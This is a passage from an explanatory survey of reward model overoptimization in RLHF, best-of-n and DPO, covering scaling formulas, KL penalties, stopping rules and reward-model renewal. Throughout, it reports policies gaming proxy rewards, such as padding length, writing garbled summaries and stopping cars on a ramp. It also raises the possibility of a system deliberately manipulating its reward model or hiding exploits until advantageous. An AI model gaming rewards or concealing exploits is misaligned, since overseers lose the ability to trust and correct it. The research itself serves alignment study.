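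Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trying many and keeping those that fitted best, so a good fit to the same data proves little. But they chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, and it still held when they tested it up to n = 60,000. This 60-fold increase in n raises KL divergence only from about 6 nats to 10, and d from about 2.4 to 3.2. They didn't test the reinforcement learning formula this way, though its fits to small distances also extrapolated to larger ones. That formula can't be right very near the starting policy, where it rises infinitely steeply.

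### The peak and the return to zero

To find where quality peaks, set the slope of each curve to zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at

d = α/2β, where V = α²/4β.

For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β ln d, so the peak is at

d = exp(α/β − 1), where V equals β times that distance.

The best-of-n curve returns to zero at d = α/β, which is twice the distance and four times the KL divergence at its peak. The reinforcement learning curve returns to zero when ln d = α/β, at e (about 2.7) times the distance and about 7.4 times the KL divergence at its peak. These multiples are the same for every α and β, as are the shares of the peak gain in the next table.

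| KL divergence, as a multiple of its value at the peak | Gain left with best-of-n | Gain left with reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 75% | 85% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 83% | 92% |
| 4 | 0% | 61% |
| 7.4 | −195% | 0% |

If the formulas hold, a run that stops at twice the ideal KL divergence, or at a quarter of it, still achieves most of the maximum gain in true quality. Past the ideal point, quality declines much more gently than in the earlier example with a one-in-a-million exploit, where it collapsed suddenly.

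Over-optimization can erase the whole gain in quality much more easily in reinforcement learning without a penalty than in best-of-n. Suppose that for best-of-n, α = 1 and β = 0.2 (invented values). Quality peaks at 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 draws, and returns to zero at 25 nats, which takes about 200 billion, far more than anyone would draw by accident. In reinforcement learning without a penalty, Gao and colleagues found that KL divergence grows roughly as the square of the number of training steps, so d, its square root, grows roughly in proportion to the steps. A run therefore loses its whole gain if it lasts about 2.7 times as long as it took to reach peak quality.

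The reinforcement learning peak is also very sensitive to proxy quality, because its distance depends exponentially on α/β. If α = 1 and β = 0.4, the peak is at 20 nats, and reducing β by 10% moves it to 35 nats. For best-of-n, the same reduction increases the peak's KL divergence by only 23%.

These results are averages over many prompts, and single prompts are much more erratic. Gao and colleagues give the example of a riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 answers was "A sponge". The best of 100, according to a proxy with 12 million parameters, was about a tornado, and the gold model rated it far lower. The best of 30,000 was about a pothole, and the gold model rated it higher than "A sponge".

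### Larger reward models, more data and larger policies

Larger proxies were harder to exploit. In both methods, β fell smoothly as the proxy grew, roughly linearly with the logarithm of its parameter count. For reinforcement learning, a single value of α fitted proxies of every size, so only β changed with proxy size. With a larger proxy, true quality peaked at a higher level and further from the starting policy.

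More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. Below that, proxies of every size did hardly better than guessing. Collecting new comparisons helped more than training on the same ones again. A proxy that guesses has a test loss of 0.693. One pass over 2,000 comparisons gave 0.686, four passes over the same 2,000 gave 0.684, and one pass over 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655.

Gao and colleagues were surprised to find that a larger policy didn't exploit the proxy sooner than a smaller one. They optimized policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same proxy. The larger one started better and gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. This would be reassuring if it held for much stronger models, but they tested only two sizes, and later experiments gave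 different results.

### A KL penalty acted like early stopping

In separate runs, Gao and colleagues added KL penalties of various strengths. At a given distance from the starting policy, the gold score was the same with a penalty as without one. A stronger penalty only made the policy settle at a smaller distance, which a developer could have achieved by stopping an unpenalized run sooner. The proxy score at a given distance was higher with the penalty, so the penalty widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores.

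This matters for the argument that limited optimization is safe, because developers often treat the penalty as a safeguard in itself. In these runs, all of its benefit came from keeping the model closer to its starting policy. But the researchers were less confident in this result than in the rest of the paper. Gao explained in a forum reply, as leogao, that it rests on seeing that the gold curves overlap, and that the researchers had seen the same pattern in other environments but not with some other training settings.

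One commenter was shocked that the two kinds of run could reach policies with different proxy scores but equal gold scores. Gao had no firm explanation but guessed that it had to do with the many extra steps a penalized run takes to cover the same distance. The commenter also argued that the pattern should not hold for a very good proxy, because a policy with a higher proxy score at a given distance would then also have a higher gold score.

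Even the runs without a penalty had some restraint, because PPO, the training algorithm, limits each update and so slows the growth of the total distance from the starting policy. Gao and colleagues didn't know why this indirect restraint seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty.

### Why KL divergence can't compare methods

Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same quality, and also far more to degrade it. Stiennon and colleagues had earlier found that when the two methods reached the same average reward, people rated their summaries about equally good, but the reinforcement learning policy was further from the starting policy.

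Best-of-n raises the proxy score with little KL divergence from the starting policy because it changes the probabilities of answers only according to their proxy scores. Two answers with the same score keep the same relative odds, so differences that don't affect the score add no divergence. The KL divergence grows with the logarithm of n, and each doubling of n adds at most 0.69 nats. Reinforcement learning changes the weights of the whole network, and each step starts from the policy the previous step produced. Many of the resulting changes may have nothing to do with the reward.

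A simplified model shows how much of the KL divergence can come from changes that don't affect the reward. Suppose an answer has many independent features, each following a standard normal distribution under the starting policy, and the reward depends on only one of them. Moving a feature's average by m adds m²/2 nats of KL divergence, so moving the rewarded feature by 2 adds 2 nats. If training also moves 1,000 irrelevant features by 0.2 each, they add another 20 nats. The total is then 22 nats, when 2 would have been enough for the same gain in reward. Because the divergence depends on the square of m, it grows as the square of the number of steps when every step pushes in the same direction.

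The waste seems to come from the training process rather than its objective. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) cites earlier work on when best-of-n becomes equivalent to the ideal policy under a KL limit. It also cites work in which best-of-n often achieved a better trade-off than reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

Gao and colleagues conclude that KL divergence is useful for comparing runs of one method but shouldn't be used to compare the amount of optimization between methods. For example, best-of-n would need about 10^109 draws to reach the 250 nats of Stiennon and colleagues' model that wrote garbled summaries. Gao and colleagues also warn that a very small, well-aimed change could substantially alter a policy's behavior with only a small increase in KL, as the examples with rare exploits showed.

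They suggest the proxy score as a better yardstick. When they plotted gold score against proxy score, the two methods looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning at first had a lower gold score than best-of-n at the same proxy score, but it later reached a higher peak. This comes close to the test that Garrabrant proposed. Local search did worse at equal proxy scores early in these runs, as feared, but its best result was not worse.

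### What α and β measure

Gao and colleagues read α as a sign of regressional Goodhart, the shortfall from selecting on noise, and β as mostly a sign of extremal Goodhart. A simple case justifies their reading of α. Suppose U and V follow a joint normal distribution under the starting policy, with correlation r. The policy at distance d that raises U the most then raises U by √2 × d of its standard deviations and V by r√2 × d of its own. Both gains grow linearly with d, and noise in the proxy only makes V grow more slowly, so β would be zero and V would never fall.

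V did fall, and Gao and colleagues think the main cause was extremal Goodhart. As the policy moves, its answers become less like those the proxy learned from, and the proxy's rules stop working. In their example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after the extra words have stopped helping. On this reading, β falls as the proxy gets larger because larger reward models are more robust on unfamiliar answers.

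A bend in the curve doesn't prove this, because heavy-tailed noise that is independent of V can also make V rise and then fall, as in Kwa and colleagues' simulations. But such noise can't push V below its starting level, and the garbled summaries look much worse than that. Kwa and colleagues also found no clear heavy tail in the two reward models they examined. Errors that grow on unfamiliar answers are the more likely explanation.

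The split between α and β is harder to defend for reinforcement learning. In the best-of-n formula, α is the slope of the curve at the starting policy, whatever the units. In the reinforcement learning formula, α is the value of V at d = 1, and what counts as a distance of 1 depends on the units. Measuring KL divergence in bits instead of nats changes α to about 0.83 × (α + 0.18β), so the new α depends on β. The finding that α is the same for every proxy size therefore holds in nats but would not hold in bits, and it can't by itself show that larger proxies leave the regressional effect unchanged.

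A commenter on Gao's forum post doubted more generally that the Goodhart effects separate so neatly. Gao replied that the case of independent, well-behaved noise can be separated cleanly but agreed that the rest is blurry. According to the paper, a third effect would look much like the regressional one. If informative answers tend to be long, a proxy may reward length, and a policy that adds length without information then raises its proxy score but not V.

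### A model as the true reward

The experiment measures how far a proxy departs from the gold model, which is itself only a proxy for what people want. In the riddle example, the gold model scored the pothole above the sponge. If labelers choose answers that merely look right, the gold model learns to favor them too, and its score will keep rising while the answers get worse in ways it doesn't measure. Gao wrote on the forum that most of the difficulty of specifying the right objective plausibly lies in this mismatch between the labels and what people intend.

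The curves may be too optimistic. Gao and colleagues note that different reward models tend to make correlated errors, and they built both their gold and proxy models from the GPT-3 family. Where the two share a mistake, optimizing for it raises both scores. Stiennon and colleagues used human labelers instead of a gold model and saw the same rise and fall, though at far fewer points and for a single task.

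The other limit is that the smooth decline was measured in models that learned to produce answers that happened to score well. Gao and colleagues didn't think these models could deliberately manipulate the reward model. A system that understood how it was being scored might find exploits far from anything in the training data, or hide them until using them was to its advantage. Gao and colleagues expect that their curves might break down for such a system, and advise caution in extrapolating them.

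### Training on preferences without a reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) works without a separate reward model. It treats τ × ln(π(y)/π₀(y)), from the earlier formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, as the reward that the policy implies for an answer y. Training then adjusts the policy to make this reward higher for the answer people preferred than for the one they rejected. One might hope that DPO escapes overoptimization because it has no separate reward model to exploit.

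In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They used DPO and two variants, IPO and SLiC, each with seven values of τ, which sets the strength of the KL constraint. GPT-4 judged how often each model's summary was better than the one in the dataset. For all three methods, this win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence from the starting policy increased. With a weak KL constraint, most models were at their best only a quarter of the way through their first pass over the data, and got worse with more training.

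A likely reason is that the training data constrain the model so little. The loss depends only on how the probabilities of the two answers change relative to each other. Suppose each answer starts with a probability of 10%. If the preferred one falls to 5% and the rejected one to 0.1%, their ratio improves by a factor of 50 and the loss goes down. But nearly 15% of the probability has moved to other answers, which nobody rated. Rafailov and colleagues found that some decline in the probability of preferred answers accompanied better summaries, but that quality dropped beyond a certain point.

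The models exploited length, among other things, and smaller models relied on it more. Correcting for length during training changed the shape of the curve but didn't stop the overoptimization, and may have made it worse. A developer couldn't have spotted the problem from the usual training statistics. For DPO and SLiC, how often a model's implied reward picked out the preferred answer had little or no relationship to how good its summaries were.

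Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula fit these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL divergence. However, a quadratic curve in d, the shape they found for best-of-n, fit them about equally well. The rise and fall is therefore better established than either formula, so the exact multiples of 4 and 7.4 are less reliable than the general shape.

The effect of policy size differed from what Gao and colleagues had found. Under the same settings, the smallest model moved much further from its starting policy and began to deteriorate almost at once, while the largest was less prone to overoptimization. The difference from Gao and colleagues' result could arise because the policy in DPO also serves as the reward model, so a larger policy is also a larger proxy.

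### Replications from 2025 and 2026

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports the same pattern across reinforcement learning from human feedback, DPO and best-of-n. Several newer experiments repeat Gao and colleagues' design with open models, so outsiders can check a result that first came from one company.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, used a gold model with 7 billion parameters and a policy with 410 million. They found that retraining the proxy on fresh comparisons reduced overoptimization, as a formula from Gao and colleagues predicts, but some remained after four rounds. They justified the small policy partly by Gao and colleagues' finding that policy size didn't affect the shape of the curve, so their results can't be used to test it.

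In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama as the gold model and Qwen models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters as proxies. Shared errors are less of a worry because the gold and proxy models came from different families. They mainly study how the best achievable quality grows with the number of comparisons, but they also prove that if true rewards are normally distributed, the earlier limit of σ√(2K) applies to gains in V, however good the data. The rising part of the curve can therefore be no steeper than a straight line in d. Best-of-n and direct reweighting by exp(U/τ) gave almost identical results, so optimizing a proxy does not always waste KL divergence the way reinforcement learning does.

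*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) tested a newer kind of proxy on creative writing. Its judges are language models that read two stories and name the better one, either immediately or after writing out their reasoning. The gold judge has 32 billion parameters and was trained on Reddit votes on stories by people. The policy repeatedly wrote pairs of stories, a smaller judge picked the winners, and DPO trained the policy on the smaller judge's choices.

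Judges that reasoned before answering were more accurate on a fixed set of human stories, but training against them usually gave worse results. In seven of eight matched comparisons, policies trained against judges that answered immediately reached a higher peak rating from the gold judge. Their ratings also fell less from the peak to the end of the run, by an average of 60 points compared with 130. In one comparison, a policy trained against a specially trained reasoning judge peaked at 803 points, but the run went on too long and its rating fell to 501. By then, a policy trained against the same model without the special training was at 542.

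A judge can even become worse to train against as it becomes more accurate. Raychev and colleagues saved one reasoning judge at several stages of its own training. The version with 79.2% accuracy on the fixed set produced a better policy than the final one, with 82.3%. Accuracy on ordinary examples is what a developer would normally check, and this is a direct case of it failing to predict what happens under optimization. (The two kinds of judge also differed in how they were trained, so the reasoning itself may not be to blame.)

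With reasoning judges, larger policies peaked earlier. The two smallest were still near their best when training ended after about 460 steps, while the 4-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 320 and the 8-billion-parameter one around step 130. The largest also had the highest peak, so its quality both rose and fell faster. Raychev and colleagues measure peaks in training steps and Gao and colleagues measure them in KL divergence, so both results could be right if larger policies moved further per step in Raychev and colleagues' runs. But Gao and colleagues' larger policy moved less per step than their smaller one. Whether stronger policies exploit a given proxy sooner remains unsettled, and this question matters most for applying these curves to future models.

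In this experiment, the weakest KL constraint gave the highest peak gold rating, 1,122 points, compared with 357 for the strongest. But the recorded distances at those peaks were about 0.9 and 0.06 nats, which suggests that these policies were still on the rising part of the curve. The distances come from smoothed records, and Raychev and colleagues warn against using them to set a safe limit.

The stories also show how much a gold score can miss. In one of the settings where the immediate judges did well, 94% of the stories the policy wrote at its peak opened with the same line. The gold judge compared stories two at a time, so it could not penalize this repetition. When Raychev and colleagues asked a different, larger model to compare stories from the two kinds of training, it preferred those from the immediate judges in 42 of 80 cases, close to chance.

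## How far can a proxy be optimized before quality falls?

The rise-and-fall curves describe reward models that researchers have already tested against a gold model. Developers would like to know in advance how far a model can safely be optimized, which presumably depends on how many comparisons the reward model was trained on. Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons helped, but they found no simple rule for how α and β change with the number of comparisons. They found weak evidence that reward models with the same test loss hold up about equally well under optimization, even if they differ in size and amount of training data.

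Aouad and colleagues propose a rule for the amount of data. In their model, the largest achievable gain in true reward, V, is roughly

σ × √(2 × the smaller of K and ln M),

where K is the KL divergence from the starting policy, M is the number of comparisons, and σ is the standard deviation of V under the starting policy. Optimizing harder therefore helps only until K reaches about ln M. Beyond that point, a further gain requires more data.

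The limit from K is the earlier σ√(2K), which has a short proof. For any quantity f and any two distributions P and Q, the average of f under P is at most KL(P ‖ Q) plus the logarithm of the average of e^f under Q. Let Q be the starting policy, P the optimized policy, and f = t(V − μ), where μ is the starting average of V and t is any positive number. If V is normal under the starting policy, the average of e^f is exp(t²σ²/2), so

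gain in V ≤ K/t + tσ²/2.

The right side is smallest when t = √(2K)/σ. The two terms are then equal and add up to σ√(2K). When K is 8 nats, for example, no policy can gain more than 4σ.

The limit from M depends on a simplified model of preference data. Aouad and colleagues assume a large stock of possible responses with independent, normally distributed true rewards. Each response suits a given prompt with probability p. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The comparisons carry no information about any other response, so choosing one of those gives only average quality. A policy can therefore do no better than pick the best of about 2pM random draws, for an expected gain of at most σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)). They also construct comparisons and policies that come within a factor of about √2 of the combined limit when both K and the amount of relevant data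 are large.

More data raises this ceiling slowly because the ceiling depends on the logarithm of M, the number of comparisons. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises ln M from 6.4 to 12.6. Ignoring p, this 500-fold increase multiplies the achievable gain by only about 1.4 and roughly doubles the KL divergence worth using. The gain grows by a larger factor if comparisons on one prompt reveal little about others, about 2.1 when p = 0.01.

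### Testing the rule

To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to generate 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, then paired the responses to each prompt. They used their 70-billion-parameter gold model to pick the better response in each pair. They increased the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts. Each prompt supplied 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered only two prompts. They trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters and tested best-of-n on 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold score at any n.

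For the smallest proxy, a curve of the form a + b√(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 99.0% for a curve in ln M, 80.3% for a curve in √M and 57.1% for a straight line in M. The difference between the first two was not statistically significant. The √(ln M) curve fitted significantly better than ln M for the two larger proxies when the labels had no noise, but ln M fitted slightly better for the smallest proxy when random noise changed about a third of the labels. The experiment is therefore good evidence that returns to data diminish steeply, but weaker evidence for the exact formula. Because the fitted curves include a constant, a, the measured peaks need not grow by the factor of 1.4.

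Aouad and colleagues trained no policies in this experiment. Both of their methods, best-of-n and reweighting by exp(U/τ), select from responses that a fixed model has already written. The methods therefore avoid the KL divergence that reinforcement learning adds through changes unrelated to the reward, but they can't reach an exploit that the model would write only after many updates. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with policy training and with human preferences to later work. They also located each peak with the gold model, which a developer wouldn't have.

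### Why a calibrated proxy leads to a plateau

Aouad and colleagues warn that the policy risks overoptimizing if K grows faster than ln M, but their proofs don't show this. In the construction that comes close to the limit, each response's proxy score, U, is its expected V given all the comparisons. A policy has no other information about V, so its average V always equals its average U. Loosening the limit on K gives the optimizer more policies to choose from, so the best average U cannot fall, and neither can average V. Once the optimizer has used all the information in the comparisons, average V levels off. The upper bounds also cover worse proxies, but they don't establish whether V falls below them.

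So V can fall only if the proxy is miscalibrated, meaning that its scores differ from what the evidence supports. A proxy can be miscalibrated even if its errors are unbiased. Suppose V has a standard deviation of 1, and a reward model's score is V plus normal noise. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 for the 99% of answers that resemble the model's training data, and 3 for the other 1%. The best guess for V is then 0.8 times the score of a familiar answer, but only 0.1 times the score of an unfamiliar one.

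The best of 10 answers by raw score is usually a familiar one, with an average V of about 1.3. The best of 10,000 is almost always unfamiliar, because the larger noise produces the highest scores, and its average V is about 0.8. If the selection used the best guess instead of the raw score, average V at n = 10,000 would be about 3.4. (Because the noise is normal, V under raw selection would eventually climb again, but very slowly.)

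This correction is the Bayesian adjustment that Smith and Winkler recommended for the optimizer's curse. It changed only the forecast when the estimates were equally noisy, but when the noise is unequal it can also change which option wins. Ordinary reward-model training fits a network to pairs of answers without pulling the scores of unfamiliar answers back towards the average. The pessimistic methods described earlier are partly attempts to add this correction.

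### Why the path turns against the true reward

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) explain the decline geometrically in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*. They consider agents with a finite number of possible situations and actions. They describe each policy by its occupancy, which is how often it takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less. A policy's expected reward is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the reward for that action in that situation. A policy can therefore be treated as a point in space and a reward as a direction, and a policy earns more the further it lies in that direction.

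The possible policies form a polytope, a flat-sided shape that usually has many more than three dimensions. Its corners are policies that never act at random. The angle between the directions of the rewards U and V, measured within the space of the polytope, indicates how good the proxy is. At zero degrees, the two rewards rank all policies identically.

Suppose training starts inside the polytope and always moves in the direction that raises U fastest. At first it moves straight along U, and V rises too if the angle between U and V is less than 90 degrees. Eventually the path reaches a wall of the polytope, beyond which no policy exists. Training can still raise U by moving along the wall, but this new direction may lower V.

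Take a flat, two-dimensional case in which the line perpendicular to the wall is 30 degrees from U, on the same side as V. Each unit of movement raises U by 1 before the wall and by 0.5 along it. What happens to V depends on its angle to U:

| Angle between U and V | Change in V per unit before the wall | Change in V per unit along the wall |
|---|---|---|
| 20° | +0.94 | +0.17 |
| 40° | +0.77 | −0.17 |

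In this case, V falls along the wall if V's angle to U is larger than 30 degrees. If the wall leaned the other way, V would keep rising at both angles. A path usually hits several walls before it reaches the highest U. Karwowski and colleagues prove that the gain in U per unit of movement never increases along the path, so each new wall brings a greater risk that V will turn down. As in Garrabrant's circle, V turns down because of a limit on what is possible, while the proxy remains the same simple function everywhere.

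In 30,400 simulations of small environments, including grids, trees and randomly generated worlds with up to 512 states, true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of cases. Each proxy was a mixture of the true reward and a random one, in varying proportions. The 19.3% figure depends on those mixtures and environments, so it isn't an estimate for language models. Proxies at a larger angle from the true reward tended to produce an earlier peak and a larger drop, as the geometry predicts. The number of states made no clear difference.

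### A safe stopping rule and its cost

The same geometry gives a rule for when to stop training. The developer sets an upper limit, θ, on the angle between U and V. Training stops when a unit of movement gains less than sin θ times as much U as a unit of movement straight along U would.

In the two-dimensional case, the gain along the wall is 0.5. This is above the threshold of 0.34 for a θ of 20 degrees, so training continues along the wall, but below the threshold of 0.64 for a θ of 40 degrees, where training stops at the wall. The rule works because a slow gain in U means the path has turned far from the direction of U. Once it has turned far enough, some true reward within θ of U would fall if training continued. Karwowski and colleagues prove that the rule picks the policy on the path with the best worst-case V.

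In Karwowski and colleagues' simulations, the rule prevented every decline but lost between 10% and 44% of the true reward on average, depending on the type of environment. The median loss was only about 0.1% in randomly generated worlds, but more than 40% in a task where the agent had to avoid falling off a cliff. The rule loses reward because it stops as soon as any true reward within θ of the proxy could fall, when most of them would still be rising. In four-fifths of the runs, the true reward would not have fallen even without the rule. Karwowski and colleagues therefore recommend it mainly where avoiding a decline is essential.

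The guarantee also depends on θ. If the real angle is larger than the developer's limit, the result can be as bad as optimizing without any rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ by sometimes evaluating V directly, for instance with expert judgment. The calculation would be very hard for a language model because every unfinished text is a separate situation. The rule also uses straight-line distance between occupancies rather than KL divergence, so it doesn't give a stopping point in nats for an ordinary training run.

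### Sudden drops in larger models

A more capable model may not follow the curve measured for a weaker one. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents on nine flawed proxies in simulations of traffic, pandemic policy and diabetes treatment and in an Atari game. They varied the number of parameters in the agents' networks by factors of 100 to 10,000. In five of the nine cases, larger networks earned a higher proxy reward and a lower true reward. In four of those five, true reward dropped suddenly at a certain network size, as the agent switched to a different strategy.

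One of these proxies rewarded average speed on a highway with an on-ramp. Smaller networks controlling cars on the ramp learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic a little. Larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp, whereas extrapolating from the smaller networks would have predicted better merging. The same exploit appeared in Laidlaw and colleagues' traffic simulation.

A simple check on ordinary behavior would not have found the problem either. In most cases, the proxy and true rewards were strongly and positively correlated, both early in training and in the trained agents. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies with three measures of how far a policy's actions differed from those of a trusted policy, usually a smaller network with acceptable behavior. Random guessing would rank a bad policy as more distant than a good one 50% of the time. Across five tasks,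 the measures did so between 45% and 89% of the time, and each fell below 60% on at least one task. These figures are rough because each task had only 10 to 23 policies, but they show that a bad policy need not look unusually distant from the trusted one.

These results are compatible with the smooth curves from language models, because Gao and colleagues followed one model as it moved away from its starting policy, while the sudden drops appeared between separately trained networks of different sizes. When Pan and colleagues instead trained one Atari agent for longer, its true reward rose with the proxy at first and then declined. In similar simulations, Laidlaw and colleagues started from a sensible policy and found that keeping the agent near it also helped. But a developer who has measured a safe distance for one model can't assume the same distance will be safe for a larger model with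 the same proxy. The effect of policy size is still unsettled for language models, so there is little evidence to rule out a sudden change.

### Renewing the reward model

Instead of stopping, a developer can collect comparisons on the current policy's answers and train a new reward model. Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement learning formula to estimate how much this helps. Suppose a run covers a total distance d, the square root of the KL divergence, in k equal rounds. Each round covers d/k and gains (d/k)(α − β ln(d/k)). Adding up the k rounds gives

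V = d(α − β ln d + β ln k).

Renewal therefore adds βd ln k to the gain from a single round of the same total length. It doesn't change the part that depends on α, so any shortfall from selecting on noise remains. With the earlier invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.4, a single round peaks at 20 nats, where V is about 1.8. Covering the same distance in four rounds would raise V to about 4.3.

The formula assumes that α and β stay the same in every round, so each new reward model must be as reliable on the current policy's answers as the original was on the starting policy's. It also assumes that the distances d of the separate rounds add up to the total distance from the starting policy. Neither assumption is certain to hold. The formula must also fail when the rounds become very short. For a fixed d, it predicts that V grows without limit as k increases, because the single-round curve is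 infinitely steep at its start and every new round repeats that start. In the example, if gold scores are normal with a standard deviation of 1, 13 rounds would exceed the limit of σ√(2K). Gao and colleagues expected the formula to break down below some minimum distance per round, but didn't know what it was.

Karwowski and colleagues propose updating the proxy only when needed. Training follows the current proxy until their stopping rule applies, then continues after a more accurate proxy and a smaller θ are obtained. They prove that this procedure ends at the best policy for V if repeated updates can bring the angle as close to zero as necessary. Human feedback does not guarantee this, because people can make the same mistake in every round.

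In an early language-model study, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), researchers retrained the reward model 19 times during reinforcement learning, using labels on the policy's latest outputs. Fresh labels were important for summarization but not for simpler tasks that changed the style of a text.

Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds, collecting fresh comparisons and training a new reward model in each, and scored the policy with a gold model. In the first round, the gold score fell below its starting level once the policy had moved more than about 200 nats. In the fourth round, it stayed positive at those distances in every setup that restarted the policy from its original starting point. Gains shrank after about three rounds. Training each reward model on the comparisons from all rounds so far worked best, partly because it provided more data. But using only the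 latest comparisons also kept the gold score from collapsing, so fresh data helped even when the amount stayed the same.

Continuing each round from the previous round's policy, the arrangement closest to Gao and colleagues' formula, did worst. The policy overoptimized in the first two rounds and never recovered, although it had a new reward model each time. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to long optimization, which had left the policy with too narrow a range of answers. Their rounds lasted 6,000 training steps each, whereas the formula is most favorable when each round stops before quality peaks, so the experiment doesn't refute the formula for short rounds. It does show that a new reward model may come too late for the policy to recover. Restarting from the original policy avoids this problem, but it means repeating the training and limits how far the policy can eventually go.

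*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a way to update the reward model without paying for new labels. The method retrains the model on the old comparisons, giving more weight to answers that the current policy has become more likely to produce. This improved results in summarization and chat. But reweighting can't help with kinds of answers that are absent from the old data, and extremal failures would be most likely on those answers.

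In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) updated the reward model more often. They trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model at Google DeepMind and used a larger reward model to simulate human choices. In the offline version, all the comparisons came from the starting policy. Another version trained a new reward model and policy after every 25,600 comparisons, and the online version updated both after every 64 comparisons. When it also chose the most informative pairs of answers to compare, the online version needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match the offline version's result with 200,000.

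This is much more improvement per unit of data than the ceiling from Aouad and colleagues might suggest. Their theory assumes someone chooses the pairs in advance, without knowing which answers are good, and they leave adaptive collection to later work. Comparisons of the current policy's answers are more useful because they concern the choices it now has to make. However, Asghari and colleagues measured success with the same simulator that supplied the training choices, so their results would not show any difference between the simulator and real people.

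Constantly renewing the reward model did not by itself make training stable. Asghari and colleagues report that earlier online methods improved for a while and then collapsed. Lowering the learning rate only delayed the collapse. They avoided it by adding a small positive number to every training signal. They also penalized KL divergence from a moving average of recent policies instead of from the starting policy. This penalty slows the policy's movement but sets no fixed limit on how far it can go, so safety at larger distances depends on the renewed reward model.

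*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 generations of chatbots that Meta built for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. For each generation, Meta collected recent conversations, renewed the proxy by training reward models on new human judgments, and updated the chatbot in a step meant to be small enough to avoid overfitting. It then compared the new chatbot with a baseline in seven-day trials with users. Seven of the eight versions deployed after the public launch increased engagement, by up to 19.4% on one measure.

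These trials let Meta check its results without relying on the reward model, and they are evidence that many small steps with renewed reward models can keep raising a chosen target. But the target was engagement, which is itself a proxy for whether the conversations were good for users. New comparisons can correct a reward model that has drifted from engagement. But if engagement and users' interests diverge, each renewed model will repeat that error, and the result will look like an improvement in the trials.

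## How far do today's training runs move, and do they exploit their rewards?

Reasoning models write out many intermediate steps before they answer. Developers train them largely on problems whose answers a program can check, and many have dropped the KL penalty from this training. *DAPO* (2025), a recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, omits the penalty on the grounds that a model learning to reason at length can move far from its starting policy anyway. Training with this recipe raised a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy from almost 0% to 50% on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition.

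*UloRL* (2025) and *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) follow *DAPO* in training without the penalty. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, by Ackermann and colleagues, reports that the developers of the open models GLM-4.5 and Olmo also dropped it, while those of Kimi kept it to stabilize training. Outsiders know less about other companies' methods. *DAPO* notes that OpenAI and DeepSeek omitted key details when they described how they trained their reasoning models.

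*DAPO* still limits each update. Training compares a token's new probability with its probability when the model wrote the current batch of answers, and stops encouraging an increase once the ratio passes 1.28. *DAPO* raised this threshold from the usual 1.2 so that rare tokens could become common faster. The limit applies to each batch separately, so a token whose probability grew by a factor of 1.28 with every batch would go from one in a million to nearly certain in 56 batches.

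Where developers keep the KL penalty, they often make it very small. Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up RL*, set its coefficient, τ, to 0.0001 when they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model at NVIDIA. Moving further stops being worthwhile at the latest when the total penalty equals the total gain in reward. For a gain of one point, that happens at 10 nats if τ is 0.1, a value Ackermann and colleagues tried in training on preferences, but only at 10,000 nats if τ is 0.0001. (The comparison is rough, because the algorithms rescale rewards.)

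Ten thousand nats is 40 times the distance at which Stiennon and colleagues' model wrote garbled summaries, though over an 8,000-token answer it is only about 1.2 nats per token. Liu and colleagues say the penalty stabilizes training, keeps answers varied and reduces overfitting to spurious rewards. It may have all these effects, but a limit this loose provides none of the useful guarantees that a small KL divergence can give.

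### Resetting the reference model

Even this small penalty eventually slowed Liu and colleagues' training. The penalty grew as the model moved away from its starting policy, until it dominated the objective and the updates shrank. Whenever progress stalled or test scores fell, Liu and colleagues replaced the reference model, from which the penalty measures distance, with a recent copy of the model in training. After eight successive runs, the model beat its original version by 14.7% in mathematics, 13.9% in coding and 54.8% on logic puzzles.

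If the reference policy is reset to the current policy during training, a KL penalty limits how far the policy moves between resets but not how far it moves in total. With reward U and penalty τ, the best policy reweights the reference's outputs by exp(U/τ). If that policy becomes the new reference, the next round multiplies by exp(U/τ) again, and after i rounds the total factor is exp(iU/τ). Ackermann and colleagues point out that the resulting policy is also the best policy for a single run with a penalty of τ/i. Enough resets can therefore make the effective penalty arbitrarily small.

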